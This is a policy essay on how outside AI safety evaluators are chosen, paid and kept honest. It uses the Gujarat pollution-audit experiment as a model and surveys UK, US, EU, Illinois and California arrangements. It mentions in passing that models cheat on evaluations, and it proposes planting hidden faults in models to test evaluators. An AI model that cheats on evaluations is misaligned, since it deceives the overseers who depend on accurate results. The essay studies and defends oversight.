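Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but the repeat checks found that 59 percent did. The auditors seem to have invented figures that were low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but didn't end it.

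Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. So the improvement came from the change in incentives, not from more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28 percent. Almost all of it came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few very dirty factories under the usual system also account for part of the average difference, and capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The evidence that auditors became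 more honest is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show what central payment alone would have done. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have helped much without the checks, because auditors could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses had an effect of their own.

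Credit ratings offer more direct evidence about payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies. One charged the companies and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies probably had more business at stake.

The Gujarat regulator approved permanent changes in 2012 and introduced them in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment. J-PAL says that factories still pay for their own audits, but the price is now fixed and software assigns the auditors at random.

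### What could carry over to AI evaluation

A fixed fee from a central pool would be the easiest part of the Gujarat audit scheme to copy. It would stop evaluators from competing on price or leniency, but it wouldn't give them access to models to test. In Gujarat, a factory that didn't submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30 percent of the factories in each group failed to submit one in the first year or so. An AI company can usually refuse an outside evaluation without penalty.

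Random assignment works best when there are many auditors who do much the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI, and most belong to a handful of organisations with different specialities. Choosing at random from all of them could assign biologists to test for deception. It would make more sense to choose among three groups that test models' hacking abilities, and the company would then get the evaluator it prefers a third of the time instead of every time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors need time to learn about the client, which would suit AI.

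Repeat checks would be much harder for AI than for pollution, where two teams can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. AI evaluators have no equally clear standard to check results against. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model can give different answers to the same question, that developers keep changing their models, and that evaluators often can't see how a model reached its answer.

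A bonus for matching a second evaluator's result would partly reward luck. One honest evaluator could easily find that a model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks while another found that it solved 50 of 100 similar ones, because the difference between two such results has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The bonus could also reward conformity. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating, and evaluators who wanted a bonus would have a reason to count it the way everyone else did.

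AI regulators could get around this problem in a way that pollution regulators can't. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. AI researchers already deliberately train models to misbehave, so a regulator could give an evaluator five models, one with a hidden fault, and check whether the evaluator reports it. This would be a good test of skill but a weaker test of honesty, because an evaluator might readily report a planted fault but keep quiet about a real one in an important client's model. Planting the fault in the client's own model would solve this, but the client would have to cooperate.

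The possible gains are also smaller than in Gujarat. AI evaluators already publish findings that companies dislike, and nobody has shown that they invent data on anything like the scale seen there. More honest reports would change what companies do only if somebody acted on them, as Gujarat's regulator did.

### How the arrangements for AI compare

The table compares the main arrangements for AI with Gujarat's permanent system. Some entries are judgements because several of the arrangements are new or only proposed.

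| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls access | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | Taxpayers | The company, for unreleased models | The government, or a company that stops sharing models |
| US review before release | The government | Taxpayers | The company, since the review is voluntary | Either side |
| EU AI Office contracts | The Office | The EU | Depends on the contract | The Office, by not renewing |
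| Nonprofit with many donors | The evaluator and the company together | Donors | The company | The company, or most of the donors together |
| Industry pool (proposed) | Depends on who runs it | AI companies together | The company | Depends on who runs it |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The company | The company | The law gives the auditor a right to what it needs | The company, at least by hiring another auditor the next year |
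| California's audit framework | Probably the company | Probably the company | Unclear | Probably the company |
| White House accord | Unclear | Probably the company | The company | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | The company or the evaluator's donors | The company | The company |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The factory, at a fixed price | State law | The regulator |

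### Government evaluators and political pressure

A government institute doesn't need to win repeat business from the companies it tests. But it depends on their cooperation almost as much as METR does, because developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, as Brundage and colleagues note. A government has more bargaining power, because it can threaten to make testing compulsory.

The British institute has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and publishes more than most government evaluators. Governments often concentrate on the risks that match their national priorities, according to Brundage and colleagues. Public funding can therefore influence the research agenda, as a foundation's funding can.

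The main objection to state funding is that politicians can change the rules or close the programme, and US rules on AI have changed quickly. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to PPC Land, he signed an order on 2 June 2026 that created a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. The government asks companies for one month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is still generous by recent standards, since Brundage and colleagues say outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks.

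Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all described the order as an important step (Fortune, 2026). They may approve of it because it is well designed or because it requires little of them. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the government has kept the details of the review confidential. On 9 September 2026 a group of organisations asked Trump to publish those details (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without published rules, it is hard to know whether the government treats every company alike.

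Governments also want their AI industries to succeed. A minister who hopes a company will build a data centre has a reason to dislike a report that damages the company. Budgets set for several years, as Britain's are, give an institute some protection. A legal right to publish without a minister's approval would give it more.

Joint testing could help too, because one government can't easily suppress a finding that other governments also have. In July 2025 eight countries and the European Commission announced a joint evaluation of AI agents. The group included Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not the United States, where most leading developers are based.

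The EU AI Office pays outside evaluators such as METR under contract, so the money doesn't come from the company under evaluation. But these contracts are for advice and don't by themselves give evaluators access to any company's models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does require companies that sign it to undergo independent external evaluation, except when they can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta hadn't signed the code by January 2026.

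### Many donors or a common pool

An evaluator with 20 donors can risk upsetting one of them, which is the main advantage of METR's approach. The protection is weaker if the donors are alike. Several large supporters of AI safety have held shares in AI companies, so a fall in share prices could reduce many donations at once. Donors with similar views may also all lose interest in the same question.

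An article in Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropic funding is unpredictable and too small to support the growth of evaluation. METR's recent fundraising makes the claim about size less convincing for the best-known evaluator, though smaller groups may still struggle. The article proposes that AI companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum bring its founding members together to provide the initial money.

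Pooling would stop a single company from cutting off an evaluator's pay after an unfavorable report. But if the Forum also chose the evaluators, its member companies could avoid paying for questions that none of them wanted answered. If the payments were voluntary, a company that disliked the results could also stop contributing.

A compulsory levy, run by an independent body, would deal with both problems. It wouldn't have to be large. A levy of 0.1% of Stargate's average planned spending would raise $125 million a year, about one and a half times the British institute's current budget.

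Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay. An insurer that covers an AI company's losses has good reason to want an accurate report, because it wants to know how likely those losses are. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion has no financial reason to distinguish between an accident that costs $2 billion and one that costs $200 billion, and safety evaluators worry most about the largest risks.

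Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these payment models, because there is too little evidence about which would work. But they warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may end up approving almost anything, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis.

### Audits required by law

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. New York had passed a similar requirement, but legislators removed it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

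The developer hires and pays the auditor. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, says that the payment can't depend on the results and that the two sides can have no other financial interest in each other. The auditor must also have expertise in the safety of advanced AI. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says the developer must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions.

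This right of access is the law's biggest advantage over philanthropic funding, since a foundation can't make a company show an evaluator anything.

In other ways, Illinois has adopted the system that failed in Gujarat. The law protects an auditor's fee for this year if its report is critical, but the developer can hire another auditor next year. Like Illinois, Gujarat had rules on auditors' qualifications and conduct, and its auditors still wrote what their clients wanted. AI auditors may do better because there are fewer of them and each has more of a reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in such markets, but note that it hasn't reliably kept American auditors honest without supervision.

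The audit also has a limited purpose. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, the auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and whether its internal controls are adequate. The most important obligation is to follow the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. A company that tested its models for nine dangerous abilities could therefore fail because it had promised to test for ten, while one that promised to test for only three could pass by doing so.

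Few people will see the full results. The developer must publish only a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It must keep the full report while it offers an advanced model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper (2026) says no state body has an explicit right to see it. That would make it hard for Illinois to repeat an auditor's checks the way Gujarat did.

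California has taken a different approach with two laws on AI audits, which Governor Gavin Newsom has signed, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The laws appear to regulate audits rather than require them. A March 2026 version of AB 1405 banned conflicts of interest and had a state agency handle reports of misconduct, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-written summary. If the final law kept those provisions, a lax auditor would have to worry about the state as well as its clients.

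Illinois and California together have most of what they would need to copy Gujarat's permanent system. Illinois requires an audit, and California has a register of auditors. If the state drew each company's auditor from a register like that and set the fee, companies could still pay for their audits but couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

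Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An outside auditor could be useful if it published its findings. But a company that disliked its auditor could replace it or abandon the accord without breaking any law.

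Anthropic and OpenAI also promised that month to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Evaluators couldn't get this access just by having a bigger budget. Payment can vary. For example, Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR.

In either case, the company grants the evaluator access and can withdraw it. Anthropic made its promise publicly, so removing a critical evaluator would be embarrassing, but the company could instead let the arrangement lapse quietly or restrict access gradually. An evaluator would be more secure with a fixed term and a public explanation of any early dismissal.

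Working side by side could also make evaluators more sympathetic to the company. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, because the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives improved. METR's earlier project inside Anthropic also produced criticism of the company's monitoring, though the project lasted only a few weeks, which is less time than friendships take to form.

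### Standards for the evaluators themselves

AVERI, a research institute that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, has proposed a more complete system. Miles Brundage of AVERI led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

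Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a nonprofit that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, under standards the government approves. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and an AI insurance company, all of which could gain from more auditing. However, not every contributor endorsed every proposal, and people with experience of evaluation are well placed to know what goes wrong.

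The proposed nonprofit resembles the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. That body decides who can audit, investigates auditors and can fine them. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and Congress didn't require them to change audit firms periodically, even though three former heads of the financial regulator had supported the idea.

Evaluators can do some of this without a law. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, RAND, AVERI and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards, and it has published its first, AEF-1. Companies negotiate the terms of each evaluation privately, so one that wants a veto over publication can look for an evaluator willing to accept it. If all the Forum's members refused such a veto, the company would have to go outside the Forum, which it could still do because Apollo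 Research and Accenture were not among the founders.
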